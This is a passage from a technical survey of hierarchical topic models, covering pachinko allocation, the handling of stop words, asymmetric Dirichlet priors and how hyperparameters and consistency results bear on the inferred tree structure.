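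Suppose that a document has 100 other words. Of these, 80 are assigned to super-topic 2, including 20 through health, and 20 to super-topic 1, including 10 through health. If we ignore the Dirichlet parameters, the first two factors give 80/100 × 20/80 = 0.2 for reaching health through super-topic 2 and 20/100 × 10/20 = 0.1 through super-topic 1. The last factor is the same for both routes, so super-topic 2 is twice as likely as super-topic 1 whatever the word is. The evidence for choosing between them comes only from the document's other words.

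After each round, the algorithm updates the weights by moment matching. For each super-topic, it calculates the mean and variance, across documents, of the share of words assigned to each sub-topic. The means set the relative sizes of the weights, and the variances set their overall scale. The algorithm also adds a little smoothing, because a sub-topic that a super-topic did not use in one round would otherwise get a weight of zero and could never return.

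### Comparisons with flat models

Li and McCallum asked five people to judge 25 pairs of topics from 1,647 NIPS abstracts. Each pair matched a sub-topic with a similar LDA topic, unlabeled and in random order, and the judges picked the more coherent and specific one. The paper's table gives these results:

| Judges who preferred the topic | Pachinko allocation | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 0 |
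| At least four | 8 | 3 |
| At least three | 16 | 9 |

In the text, however, the authors say that pachinko allocation won a majority in 19 pairs. With five judges and no ties, every pair has a majority winner, so 16 and 9 correctly add up to 25, and 19 does not fit. The discrepancy matters because, if each pair were a coin toss, pachinko allocation would win at least 16 about 11% of the time, but at least 19 less than 1% of the time. The five unanimous wins are better evidence, though few. The judges also saw only sub-topics, so the test did not examine how the super-topics grouped them.

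The next test measured the probability of held-out NIPS abstracts. LDA did best with 40 topics, the correlated topic model with 60, and pachinko allocation with 160 sub-topics. In a longer paper also called *Pachinko Allocation*, Li and McCallum (2008) convert the best results into bits per word: 11.43 for LDA, 11.31 for the correlated topic model and 11.29 for pachinko allocation. Pachinko allocation gives a held-out word about 10% more probability than LDA does, but only about 1% more than the correlated topic model does.

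Some of pachinko allocation's lead over LDA may come from the Dirichlet parameters rather than from super-topics. According to the longer paper, LDA's parameters were all set to 1.0, while pachinko allocation could adapt its weights to the data. With 160 topics, LDA's setting favors documents that spread their words over many topics, which short abstracts rarely do.

The authors generated 1,000 artificial documents from each fitted model and averaged the probability of a real document under their word distributions, which avoided the unreliable harmonic mean method. But few artificial documents resemble any particular real one, and Wallach and colleagues found in tests on flat LDA that simple estimators of this type usually underestimated the probability by a large amount. The hierarchical and nonparametric versions below were evaluated in the same way, so the sizes of their leads are also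 uncertain.

Classification gave a more direct comparison. Li and McCallum trained a separate model on each of five computer newsgroups and assigned each test message to the group whose model gave it the highest probability. Pachinko allocation classified 87.34% of 1,209 messages correctly and LDA 84.70%, a difference of about 32 messages, and pachinko allocation did better in all five groups. In the longer paper, they also tested document retrieval and found no significant difference between the two models.

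That paper also reduced the computation the model required. With 100 super-topics and 800 sub-topics, each word has 80,000 possible paths, and one round of sampling on 1.3 million research abstracts took almost a day. The paper's faster sampler mostly skipped topics not already assigned to either the document or the word, which cut the average to about 120 paths per word.

Long fitting times still discouraged experiments with deeper graphs. Srivastava and Sutton (2018), in *Variational Inference In Pachinko Allocation Machines*, trained a neural network to infer the topic proportions, which cut the fitting time from 594 minutes to 11 in one comparison. They then tested a fifth level. On newsgroup messages with 50 sub-topics, it left topic coherence, a measure of how much a topic's top words tend to occur together, unchanged at 0.24. Coherence rose slightly in some of their other comparisons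 and fell slightly in others.

### Words for the upper nodes

Super-topics without word distributions cannot represent the vocabulary that several specific topics share. *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation* (Mimno, Li and McCallum, 2007) gives the root and every super-topic a word distribution too. In this model, called hierarchical pachinko allocation, parent topics hold shared vocabulary, as they do in hierarchical LDA, but a sub-topic can have several parents.

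They tried two ways of deciding which node on a path produces a word. In the level version, each pair of a super-topic and a sub-topic has its own probabilities for the three levels, which all documents share. In the exit version, the Dirichlet distribution at every upper node includes an extra option to stop and produce the word there, so a super-topic with 20 sub-topics has 21 options.

Mimno and colleagues fitted the models to 5,000 abstracts from 11 medical journals. They report that hierarchical pachinko allocation improved the held-out log probability by 1.1% over hierarchical LDA. They also measured the mutual information between a word's top-level topic and its journal, which is zero if the topic provides no information about the journal. The mutual information was 0.26 for hierarchical LDA, 1.23 to 1.37 for the level version and 0.16 to 0.76 for the exit version.

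These ranges leave out the runs with 10 sub-topics, for which the paper's tables list identical figures for both versions. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. The paper's text gives a different range for the level version, 1.35 to 1.54.

Flat LDA matched the journals about as well as hierarchical pachinko allocation did, so a good match is not evidence of a hierarchy. The super-topics of plain pachinko allocation were almost independent of the journals, even though the collection had been chosen for its distinct fields. They may have captured real patterns of co-occurrence, but they were not the broad subject divisions that a reader would expect at the top of a hierarchy.

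The shared sub-topics are easier to recognize. In the medical abstracts, leukemia belongs mainly to one super-topic, while topics about genes, neurons or patients appear under several. In a collection of newsgroup messages, super-topics on Christianity, cryptography and Middle East politics share a sub-topic with the words "agree", "reason", "matter" and "statement". Its words are about arguing, which people do in all three groups. (Words common to the whole collection raise a separate problem: in plain pachinko allocation, they tend to form a sub-topic under every super-topic.)

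### Inferring the number of nodes

The analyst still had to choose how many super-topics and sub-topics to use. Li, Blei and McCallum (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation*, which first appeared in 2007, replaced these choices with a prior built from Chinese restaurant processes. Each document is a restaurant and each word a customer:

1. The customer chooses an entryway, which leads to a section of the restaurant with a certain category. The category is the super-topic.
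2. In that section, the customer chooses a table. A new table gets a menu, either one that the same category already uses or a new one.
3. Each new menu gets a dish from a list that all categories share. The dish is the sub-topic, and it produces the word.

Every choice follows the usual Chinese restaurant process. Each category has its own menus, so each super-topic develops its own set of sub-topics, though super-topics can share sub-topics because the dishes are common to all categories. A super-topic is now linked to a sub-topic only if at least one word has been assigned to that pair.

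Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial documents generated from four known graphs, with two to four super-topics and four to ten sub-topics. It assigned 96% to 99% of the words to the right sub-topic. It assigned 96% to 99.9% to the right super-topic on three of the graphs, but only 82% on the other, because it had split one super-topic into three. These percentages don't measure whether the method recovered the exact set of links.

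On the NIPS abstracts, it found 43 super-topics and 143 sub-topics. On two other collections, computer newsgroups and research abstracts, it predicted held-out text significantly better than hierarchical LDA and about as well as the best pachinko models with hand-picked numbers of topics.

For the newsgroups, however, models with 20, 50 and an average of 67 super-topics were statistically tied. Li and McCallum had found much the same on the NIPS abstracts, where 50 super-topics were not significantly better than 20. The number of super-topics is poorly determined, at least by this measure. One reason, in the fixed-size model, is that the root's parameters are equal, so all super-topics are equally common on average. If one combination of topics is twice as common as the others, the model can represent it with two nearly identical super-topics.

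### One parent or several

On average, a super-topic in the NIPS graph had 19 children. That makes about 817 links to 143 sub-topics, or nearly six parents per sub-topic, where a tree would allow one. Many of these links may be weak, since a single word is enough to create a link. Still, the model didn't require a sub-topic to have more than one parent, and some of the sharing makes sense. For example, a sub-topic on classification appears under both image recognition and neural networks.

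Mimno and colleagues argue against using a single tree. In their example, language processing and computer vision both rely on machine learning, so hierarchical LDA has to either place both fields beneath machine learning or split up the machine learning vocabulary. Paisley and colleagues later made much the same argument with sports and medicine.

But the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process avoids this problem by letting documents mix paths while still giving each topic only one parent. Pachinko allocation allows both mixed paths and shared children, so its better predictions than hierarchical LDA could come from either feature or both. A comparison with a tree that allows mixed paths would separate the two effects, but none of the three original pachinko papers includes one.

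The cooking example holds even without the one-path rule, because health belongs to two overlapping groups of topics and a tree with a single health node cannot include both groups as separate branches. A single tree is therefore too restrictive for ordinary text if its links mean that topics tend to occur together. The example is much weaker evidence against a tree whose links mean that one subject is a special case of another, because health can occur with both cooking and insurance without being a kind of either.

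Without a tree, it is also harder to show that the data determine how the topics are arranged. There are more possible graphs than trees, and plain super-topics affect the text only through the proportions of their sub-topics. Chakraborty and colleagues later proved that a topic hierarchy can be identified from long documents under certain conditions, but they assumed a finite rooted tree, in which no node has more than one parent.

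## Where words shared by all documents go, 2006 to 2009

Hierarchical LDA puts the words that a whole collection shares in the root topic, while pachinko allocation puts them in a sub-topic, at the opposite end of the hierarchy. Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix (2017) point out in *Assessing Topic Model Relevance* that a topic model has to put these words in some topic, because it accounts for every word in a document and cannot give frequent words a low probability in all its topics. Of the conference abstracts they studied, 99% contained "the".

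Many analysts avoid the problem by deleting such words, called stop words, before they fit a model. Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017), in *Pulling Out the Stops*, found that about 500 stop words from a standard list made up 40% to 50% of the text in two collections. When these words stay in, where they end up depends largely on the form of the model, so a root topic full of them may reveal little about the documents.

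### Two equally good places for "the"

Suppose that function words make up 40% of every document, always in the same relative frequencies $s$, and that the other 60% comes from content topics $\phi_k$ in proportions $\theta_k$. Because the proportions sum to one,

$$0.4\,s + 0.6\sum_k \theta_k \phi_k = \sum_k \theta_k\,(0.4\,s + 0.6\,\phi_k).$$

On the left, the function words have their own component, which could be a root topic. On the right, they have no separate component and make up 40% of every topic. Both sides give each document exactly the same word probabilities.

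As with the two kinds of sports topic, the data can distinguish these arrangements only if the share of general words varies between documents. It probably does in real collections, but the variation is hard to see in short texts. In a 100-word abstract with an expected 40 function words, chance alone moves the count up or down by about 5. When the evidence is this weak, the prior has a lot of influence.

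### The root or a sub-topic

Every path in hierarchical LDA passes through the root, so one copy of "the" there can serve all the documents. Blei and colleagues printed the level of each word in an abstract about maximum flow, and about two thirds of the words are at the root. These include "method", "analysis" and "data" as well as "the" and "of", so the root also holds general computer science vocabulary.

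The same paper shows ten randomly chosen topics from a flat LDA model with 50 topics, and "the" is among the five most probable words in all ten. Blei and colleagues conclude that flat LDA's topics are generally less interpretable. They say that deleting function words beforehand is a reasonable fix for English text but would not work for other kinds of data, such as visual scenes.

In plain pachinko allocation, only the sub-topics produce words. Most documents draw on only a few super-topics, so each super-topic needs access to the common words, which one shared sub-topic can supply. Li and McCallum fitted the model to 4,000 research abstracts, and all the super-topics in their diagram share a sub-topic whose words include "abstract", "based", "paper", "approach" and "present".

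Hierarchical pachinko allocation changed the model so that the root could produce words itself, which moved the most common words from the bottom of the graph to the root. When Mimno and colleagues applied it to newsgroup messages, the root's top words were "writes", "article", "don", "time" and "apr".

### A separate background distribution

In 2006, Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, gave common words a distribution outside the topics. In their model, each word in document $d$ comes from one of three sources:

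$$p(w \mid d) = \lambda_{d0} \sum_t \theta_{dt}\,\phi_t(w) + \lambda_{d1}\,\psi_d(w) + \lambda_{d2}\,\Omega(w)$$

The first source is an ordinary set of topics. The second, $\psi_d$, covers words specific to one document, such as a name that recurs in one article and rarely appears elsewhere. The third, $\Omega$, is a background distribution shared by the whole collection. The weights $\lambda_d$ give the proportion of the document that comes from each source, and are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal 0.3.

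With 200 topics, the fitted models divided the words as follows:

| Collection | Topics | Document's own words | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| US patents | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Associated Press articles | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| *Federal Register* documents | 39% | 50% | 11% |

These background shares are far below 40%, and the published lists of top background words contain no "the" or "of". The list for the NIPS papers starts with "set", "number" and "results", and the list for the patents starts with "fig", "end" and "extend". The authors had evidently removed the ordinary stop words first, as they say they did for a set of news articles. The background distribution then absorbed the next most common words, which are specific to each collection and would not be on any standard stop-word list.

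Mathematically, $\Omega$ is one more topic with a different prior on its share. Under the prior, each source has an average share of one third. The 200 topics divide their third, so each averages 1/600, and the background averages 200 times as much. A word that fits the background and some topic equally well will usually be assigned to the background. But the prior is weak, and a document of a few hundred words can easily override it.

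Chemudugunta and colleagues also tried a version without the background distribution, which holds the words common to all documents. Both versions retrieved relevant documents better than LDA did, and the differences between the two were not significant. The improvement in retrieval must therefore have come mainly from the document-specific words.

### An asymmetric prior in flat LDA

If a background distribution is only a topic with a larger prior share, flat LDA should be able to produce one without any new machinery. In 2009, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, in *Rethinking LDA*, showed that it can. Most users of LDA had given all topics the same Dirichlet parameter, which makes them equally common on average. Wallach and her coauthors let the parameters differ. They wrote the parameter of topic $t$ as $\alpha m_t$, where the $m_t$ sum to one. If $N_{t|d}$ of the $N_d$ words seen so far in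 document $d$ belong to topic $t$, then the next word belongs to it with probability

$$\frac{N_{t|d} + \alpha m_t}{N_d + \alpha}.$$

They fitted LDA with 50 topics to 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology and left the stop words in. They then ranked the topics by how many words each one accounted for:

| Rank | Symmetric prior: weight | Top words | Asymmetric prior: weight | Top words |
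|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | a, field, emission, an | 0.895 | the, a, of, to |
| 5 | 0.080 | a, the, carbon, and | 0.187 | carbon, nanotubes, nanotube, catalyst |
| 10 | 0.080 | the, of, a, to | 0.043 | sub, is, c, or |
| 20 | 0.080 | of, a, surface, the | 0.061 | fullerene, compound, fullerenes |
| 30 | 0.080 | the, a, and, to | 0.044 | material, particles, coating, inorganic |

With the asymmetric prior, one very common topic holds most of the function words, and most of the other topics are recognizable subjects. The function-word topic is about 20 times as likely as a topic on materials and coatings to supply the next word in a document where neither has appeared yet.

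The symmetric prior makes this arrangement extremely improbable. With 50 weights of 0.080, it implies that a given topic will supply more than 40% of the words in fewer than one document in a hundred, but a topic devoted to function words would have to supply roughly that share in document after document. Mixing function words into all the topics avoids this low prior probability and, by the equation above, can fit the text just as well.

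No topic was designated in advance as the common one. The $m_t$ had a prior of their own that included the symmetric case as a limit, so the fit could have stayed close to symmetry if that had described the abstracts better. An asymmetric prior on the words within topics brought no real benefit. Such a prior raises the probability of frequent words in every topic, which makes the topics more alike.

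Allowing unequal topic weights raised the average joint log probability of the words and their topic assignments, per word, from −6.91 to −6.62 on the patents. The gain was only 0.03 on newspaper articles and newsgroup messages with stop words removed. This suggests that most of the benefit on the patents came from handling function words, though the collections also differ in other ways. On held-out patent abstracts the gain was smaller, about 3% to 5% more probability per word.

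The separation is incomplete. The tenth-ranked topic in the table still has "is" and "or" near the top, mixed with fragments of formulas. Schofield and colleagues later fitted 50 topics to *New York Times* articles with the stop words left in. Average topic coherence was 0.060 when they optimized the Dirichlet parameters and 0.055 when they did not, and removing the stop words raised it to more than 0.12 in both cases. Optimizing the parameters had evidently not cleared stop words out of most topics' top words. Removing the stop words after fitting instead of before made almost no difference to coherence or to the probability of held-out text, so they seem to have done little harm to the rest of the model.

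The result for flat LDA makes the earlier comparisons harder to interpret. Pachinko allocation learns unequal weights for its sub-topics, and Wallach and colleagues note that earlier studies had not established whether its robustness to common words came from the graph or from those weights. The comparison between hierarchical and flat LDA has the same problem. A clean root topic is convenient for a reader, but a flat model with a suitable prior can provide much of that convenience.

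### What a root topic can show about nesting

Hierarchical LDA would find a root topic of function words in any ordinary English collection, even one made up of unrelated subjects. A general topic at the root with narrower topics beneath it therefore does not show that the documents have a hierarchical structure.

Consider a collection of articles about soccer, hockey and cooking. There are four ways to arrange these subjects in a tree: any two of them can share a branch, or all three can hang directly from the root. Each group of words fits the trees that have a node covering exactly the articles in which the words occur:

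| Words | Articles that use them | Trees that fit |
|---|---|---|
| "the", "of" | all | all four |
| "pitch" | soccer | all four |
| "score" | soccer and hockey | only the tree that pairs soccer with hockey |
| "ice" | hockey and cooking | only the tree that pairs hockey with cooking |

Function words fit every tree equally well, including the one with no intermediate groups, so they can't be evidence for any of them. For the same reason, a sparse autoencoder latent that fired on nearly every input would be no evidence of which features are nested. "Score" is informative because it rules out three of the four trees. If "ice" is as widespread among its articles as "score" is among its own, no single tree fits both words, so words shared by only some documents can also be evidence against a hierarchy.

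A small simulation shows that LDA can put shared words in a separate topic even when the data were generated without a hierarchy. In *Topic Significance Ranking of LDA Generative Models*, AlSumait, Barbará and colleagues (2009) generated documents from three topics, about rivers, banking and factories, and then fitted LDA with five topics. "News" and "reporter" each had a probability of 5% in all three original topics. One of the two published lists of fitted topics includes a separate topic for "reporter" and "news". In the other list, the two words are in different topics, each together with "bank".

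"Bank" also got a topic of its own in the first list. It belongs to the river and banking topics but not to the factory topic, so it resembles the vocabulary of a mid-level parent. But "money" belongs to the banking and factory topics, and these two overlapping pairs cannot both be branches of one tree. A topic that only some documents share can therefore also arise without nesting. The simulation was very small, with 16 documents of about 16 words in each of six samples, and the fit had two more topics than necessary, so it had to assign some words to the extra topics.

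A high coherence score doesn't make a root topic better evidence. Fan and colleagues show that one standard coherence measure is highest when a topic's top words appear in every document. Among posts from autism forums, "and" and "the" occur together in 58%, but "autism" and "child" in only 3%. They argue that correcting for how common each word is doesn't remove this weakness. In experiments by Schofield and colleagues, though, function words lowered a corrected score.

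A mid-level topic, such as networking in the computer science tree, is better evidence when several narrower topics under it share vocabulary that other branches lack. Its presence alone is weak evidence, because every path in a three-level tree has a middle topic.

Flat LDA can also find candidates for such parents. In the model that AlSumait and colleagues fitted to 20 newsgroups, a topic containing "church", "catholic", "christian" and "religion" matched two newsgroups about religion. They describe it as a background topic for the two groups, and their method for ranking topics by significance scored it 4.33, compared with 19.06 for a topic about "god", "jesus" and "christ". The method lowers a topic's score for being spread widely over documents, which would penalize a genuine parent. However, the topic about "god" and "jesus" matched the same two newsgroups even more closely, so these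 scores are no evidence that either topic is the parent of the other. If the topics were nested, the messages that used the narrower one would be a subset of those that used the broader one.

Even a clear pattern of shared words may reflect style rather than subject matter. Mimno and colleagues found that newsgroups on religion, cryptography and politics shared words about arguing. They add that sports and computer games both use "games", "players" and "points". Hierarchical LDA could collect these words in one topic only by placing both subjects beneath it. The simulations of hierarchical LDA don't show how often such a parent topic appears without real nesting, because all the simulated documents were generated from trees.

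## How priors set the size and depth of the tree, from 2010

Hierarchical LDA infers its tree from the documents, but its hyperparameters influence the number of topics and the tree's depth. Blei and colleagues warned in their longer paper, finalized in 2010, that these settings affect the tree's "size, shape, and character". Later experiments showed that the effect can be very large, and theoretical work showed that adding documents does not always remove it.

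### What the four hyperparameters do

| Hyperparameter | What it sets | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | how evenly a topic spreads its probability over the vocabulary | fewer, broader topics |
| $\gamma$ | how readily a document starts a new branch | more branches at every node |
| $m$ | the average fraction of the remaining words that each level takes | more words near the root |
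| $\pi$ | how closely documents keep to that average | less variation between documents |

The sampler adds $\eta$ to the count of every word in a topic, so $\eta$ determines how quickly a new topic can specialize. The *Journal of the ACM* abstracts have a vocabulary of 1,539 words. Suppose a new topic has produced 30 words so far, five of them "queue". If $\eta$ = 0.5, the next word is "queue" with probability 0.7%, because the prior counts for as much as 770 words, compared with only 30 real ones. If $\eta$ = 0.01, the probability is 11%. A small $\eta$ therefore lets a topic that serves only one or two abstracts improve the fit, and the tree grows.

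The paper's text mixes up $m$ and $\pi$ in places. One passage suggests $\pi = 0.5$ and $m = 100$ as examples of large values, and the description of the journal experiments gives two values for $m$, 100 and 0.5, and none for $\pi$. The definition settles the matter. Each stick-breaking fraction has the distribution

$$V_\ell \sim \text{Beta}(m\pi,\ (1-m)\pi),$$

which has mean $m$, so $m$ must lie between 0 and 1. The experiments must have used $m = 0.5$ and $\pi = 100$. (A formula for the sampler also has $1-m$ where the definition implies $m$, but at 0.5 the two are equal.)

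These settings give a strong prior, under which about 95% of documents take between 40% and 60% of their words from the root. The prior has the same weight as 100 observed words, and the average abstract has about 127. If 90 of those 127 words come from the root, the estimated root share is (50 + 90)/(100 + 127), or 62%, although the actual share is 71%.

When the tree has no depth limit, $m$ also affects how much of it the documents use. An average abstract has about one word below the seventh level with $m = 0.5$ and about 27 with $m = 0.2$.

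### Twenty-five topics or 140

Adding up the restaurant rule's probability of a new table over $D$ documents gives the number of branches that the prior expects below the root:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + i - 1}.$$

For $\gamma = 1$ this is about 6.9 for the 536 computer science abstracts and about 10.0 for the 12,913 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Applying the same rule again inside each branch gives the expected size of a three-level tree:

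| Journal | Abstracts | Expected branches below the root, $\gamma = 1$ | Expected topics in total, $\gamma = 1$ | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | 6.9 | 32 | 25 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | 7.7 | 39 | 52 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 12,913 | 10.0 | 62 | 56, with a lower $\gamma$ |

The trees that Blei and colleagues found are about as large as the prior alone would predict. That could be a coincidence, since the prior allows a wide range of sizes and the words in the abstracts can move a tree's size far from the average. The words probably did so for the largest journal, since the lower $\gamma$ there suggests that $\gamma = 1$ had produced a tree too large to read. The count of 56 topics therefore partly reflects the need to fit the tree on a page.

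Blei and colleagues fitted trees to the computer science abstracts twice, which allows a more direct comparison. The three-level tree with fixed hyperparameters had 25 topics. The tree with unlimited depth and inferred hyperparameters, which they compared with flat LDA, had about 140 topics, or one for every three abstracts in each fit.

The extra depth and the inferred hyperparameters were introduced together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the increase. The authors suggest that an analyst who wants to explore a collection can try various settings until the tree is useful, while one who wants good predictions should infer them. This is sensible advice, but it means that the number of topics in these abstracts depends on the purpose of the analysis. The paper prints only the tree with 25 topics, so readers cannot check whether databases and networking are still separate branches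 in the larger one.

### The same collection at different settings

Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*, varied $\eta$ systematically. They fitted three-level hierarchical LDA ten times at each value to collections that people had already sorted into categories. Two of these were 11,967 abstracts from the Web of Science, a database of research papers, and 32,774 Amazon product reviews. The table shows the range over the ten runs:

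| $\eta$ | Abstracts: second level | Abstracts: third level | Reviews: second level | Reviews: third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 482–652 | 1,751–2,242 | 108–148 | 561–654 |
| 0.01 | 68–93 | 325–453 | 23–36 | 108–122 |
| 0.2 | 2–5 | 6–13 | 3 | 5–6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2–3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Human categories | 7 | 33 | 6 | 27 |

The number of second-level topics for the abstracts falls from several hundred to two as $\eta$ rises. Some value between 0.01 and 0.2 would probably give about seven, but an analyst without the human categories would have no reason to choose it. Neither the likelihood nor the paper's measure identified a good value.

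Runs at the same setting also differed by as many as 170 second-level topics. They differed much less when $\eta$ was large, but the trees then had almost no branches, so consistent results across runs do not guarantee a correct tree. Koltcov and colleagues conclude that hierarchical LDA is too unstable for practical use.

That conclusion may be too strong. Blei and colleagues got 25 topics from only 536 abstracts with $\eta$ between 0.5 and 2.0, values at which the later study found hardly any topics. The other hyperparameters, the preparation of the text or the software must also matter a great deal. The later study also doesn't establish whether the runs differ because many trees are about equally probable or because the sampler gets stuck. Chen and colleagues give a reason to suspect the sampler. If it has merged two topics that already have a subtree beneath them, it can separate them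 only by creating a new sibling node and moving some of the descendants there, which it can hardly do by moving one document at a time.

Koltcov and colleagues' own measure, Renyi entropy, depends on how many words have more than average probability in each topic and how much probability those words hold together. It is high when a few topics cover everything and also when many topics are nearly uniform, so a minimum in between may indicate a good number of topics. They tried it on two other models as well:

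- In hierarchical pachinko allocation, the minimum depended on $\eta$. For the Amazon reviews it moved from 19 topics at $\eta = 0.001$ to 3 at $\eta = 1$. The measure fluctuated too much to be useful at the third level.
- The other model, hierarchical additive regularization, fits one flat model per level and then links them. It was the most stable of the three. On the abstracts, the entropy had one minimum at 10 topics and another at 36 to 42, fairly close to the 7 fields and 33 areas. On the reviews, the minima were at 10 and 38, compared with 6 and 27 human categories.

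For two collections with only one level of human categories, the entropy had a single minimum. The authors treat this as a way to detect whether a collection is hierarchical. They tested only four collections, though, and one of the supposedly flat ones, 20 Newsgroups, has several groups about computers that could form a broader category. The measure also counts topics but does not assess the links between them.

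### A separate prior on depth

In hierarchical LDA, every document follows a path to the bottom of the tree, and $m$ and $\pi$ determine how far down its words go. Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan (2010), in *Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data*, let a whole document stop at any node. The first document stops at depth $j$, if it gets that far, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha_0\lambda^j},$$

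where the root has depth 0 and $\lambda$ is at most 1. If it doesn't stop, it moves to a child, and a hyperparameter $\gamma$ controls branching as before. Later documents follow the same scheme but are more likely to stop where others have stopped. As *Inferring clonal evolution of tumors from single nucleotide somatic mutations* (2012) puts it in applying the method to cancer cells, $\alpha$ controls the height of the tree and $\gamma$ its width.

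For example, if $\alpha_0 = 10$, the first document is most likely to stop three steps below the root when $\lambda = 0.5$ and one step below it when $\lambda = 0.1$.

Adams and colleagues infer all three hyperparameters along with the tree, but within ranges that they choose. When they arranged 50,000 small images in a tree, they restricted $\alpha_0$ to between 10 and 50, $\lambda$ to between 0.05 and 0.8, and $\gamma$ to between 1 and 10. Within these ranges, the first image has at most a one in 11 chance of staying at the root. Choosing ranges for the hyperparameters is usually a weaker assumption than choosing their values.

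They also built a topic model on this prior, in which each node holds a set of topic proportions instead of a topic. All documents at a node share these proportions, and a child's proportions vary around its parent's. The tree therefore organizes the documents, and the topics have no hierarchy. On 1,740 NIPS papers, the best tree model predicted held-out text better than the best flat LDA model in all ten splits of the data. This advantage appeared only with small numbers of topics. The sampler was somewhat sensitive to the starting value of the hyperparameter that ties children to parents.

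### Whether more data corrects the number of branches

A prior usually matters less as data accumulate, so one might expect a large enough collection to reveal the right number of branches whatever $\gamma$ is. For a simpler relative of hierarchical LDA, this is false. A Dirichlet process mixture sorts observations into clusters by the Chinese restaurant process and gives each cluster one distribution, from which all its members come. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, considered data from a mixture that really has $t$ components. They proved that, if $\gamma$ is fixed, the posterior probability of $t$ clusters does not converge to 1:

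$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ p(K_n = t \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) < 1$$

Here $K_n$ is the number of clusters among the first $n$ observations. The proof covers many common distributions, including the multinomial distribution used for word counts.

Miller and Harrison trace the problem to the sizes of the clusters, not to the growing number of tables that the restaurant process expects as customers arrive. With $\gamma = 1$, the prior probability that all $n$ observations share one cluster is $1/n$. The probability that exactly one sits alone and the rest share a cluster is $1/(n-1)$, because any of the $n$ observations could be the one alone. The prior therefore gives almost the same probability to the correct single cluster and to a version with one stray observation.

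The data do not determine the number of clusters either, because giving one observation its own cluster lowers the probability of the data only by a limited factor that does not grow with the number of observations, $n$. In simulations with four true components, the posterior samples often contained four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones.

Miller and Harrison regard using a Dirichlet process mixture to count components as a misuse of the model rather than evidence of a defect. The model still estimates the overall distribution of the data well, because tiny extra clusters hardly affect the estimate. For counting components, they recommend a prior directly on the number of components, but warn that the count may still be badly wrong if the assumed distributions are wrong.

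They also conjectured that a prior on $\gamma$ might not help. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that it does help in some cases. The odds of $t+1$ clusters against $t$ include a factor that depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is fixed, this factor is $\gamma$, whatever the number of observations $n$. If $\gamma$ has a prior, the factor is the average value of $\gamma$ given $t$ clusters, which falls roughly as $1/\log n$. The posterior probability of extra clusters then goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the posterior for $\gamma$ concentrates at zero.

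Their theorem has strict conditions:

- The prior on $\gamma$ must give enough weight to values near zero and little to large ones. In one worked example, a gamma prior with a rate of at least 38 is sufficient. With shape 1 and rate 38, the average $\gamma$ is only 0.026.
- The components must be copies of one distribution on the real line, shifted to different positions, and each must cover only a limited interval.
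- These intervals must not overlap.
- The model must have the correct form for the components. The authors expect that even a slight error would probably make the number of clusters grow without limit.

Convergence can also be very slow. Going from a thousand observations to a million only halves $1/\log n$.

### What carries over to topic trees

Chen and colleagues point out that hierarchical LDA becomes a Dirichlet process mixture if the tree has two levels and the root supplies almost no words. Each document then comes from a single topic. Miller and Harrison's theorem applies here if document length is limited, so with a fixed $\gamma$ the number of branches does not converge to the true number.

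The theorem does not cover full hierarchical LDA, where documents mix topics from several levels. But the reasoning about cluster sizes still applies to the prior at every node, because every node uses the restaurant rule. A stray document could therefore start its own branch at any node. This reasoning does not show whether the words in the documents usually prevent that in a deeper tree.

Even in the two-level case, the practical effect may be small. The factor by which a separate cluster lowers the probability of the data depends on the length of the documents but not on their number, and it can be enormous for a document of a hundred words. The theorem rules out certainty in the limit but doesn't imply that an ordinary collection will produce visible extra branches. The hundreds of topics that Koltcov and colleagues found at small $\eta$ need another explanation, such as how easily very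 sparse topics fit a handful of documents.

The positive result of Ascolani and colleagues transfers less well. Blei and colleagues put a gamma prior on $\gamma$ in their 140-topic experiment, which is the right kind of prior if its rate is high enough. But documents are not numbers on a line, and with a Dirichlet prior every topic gives every word some probability, so any document could have come from any branch and the branches always overlap. Real documents also do not follow the model exactly. So there is no guarantee that the inferred hyperparameters led to the right number of topics.

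Both theorems are about the number of clusters, but a tree can have the wrong number of nodes and still have the right main branches. A branch that holds a third of the documents is much better evidence of structure than one that holds two documents. Analysts often delete tiny clusters before counting, but Miller and Harrison left open whether this converges to the right number as the amount of data grows.

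Some tree models avoid this difficulty. *Phylogenetic latent space models for network data* (2025) proves that the posterior for its tree converges on the truth. Its leaves are the known nodes of a network, so only finitely many branching patterns are possible, and the proof relies on this. In hierarchical LDA, the leaves are unknown and their number has no upper limit.

### When the prior chooses the topics

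The prior can affect the content of topics as well as their number. In *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms for Text Analysis*, Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2022) prove that the topics and proportions of flat LDA are not identifiable, even up to relabelling. Another factorization of $A\Theta$ exists whenever the topics are linearly independent and every word has positive probability in every topic. Practically every set of topics drawn from the usual Dirichlet priors meets these conditions.

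The guarantee in *Learning Topic Models* does not apply here, because Ke and colleagues do not assume a known distribution for the proportions. The data then determine $A\Theta$ at best, so the choice among its factorizations depends on the prior.

To measure how much this choice matters, they keep the prior on $A\Theta$ fixed and consider every prior on topics and proportions compatible with it. Their algorithm draws values of $A\Theta$ from the posterior, factorizes each in many ways, and records the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest.

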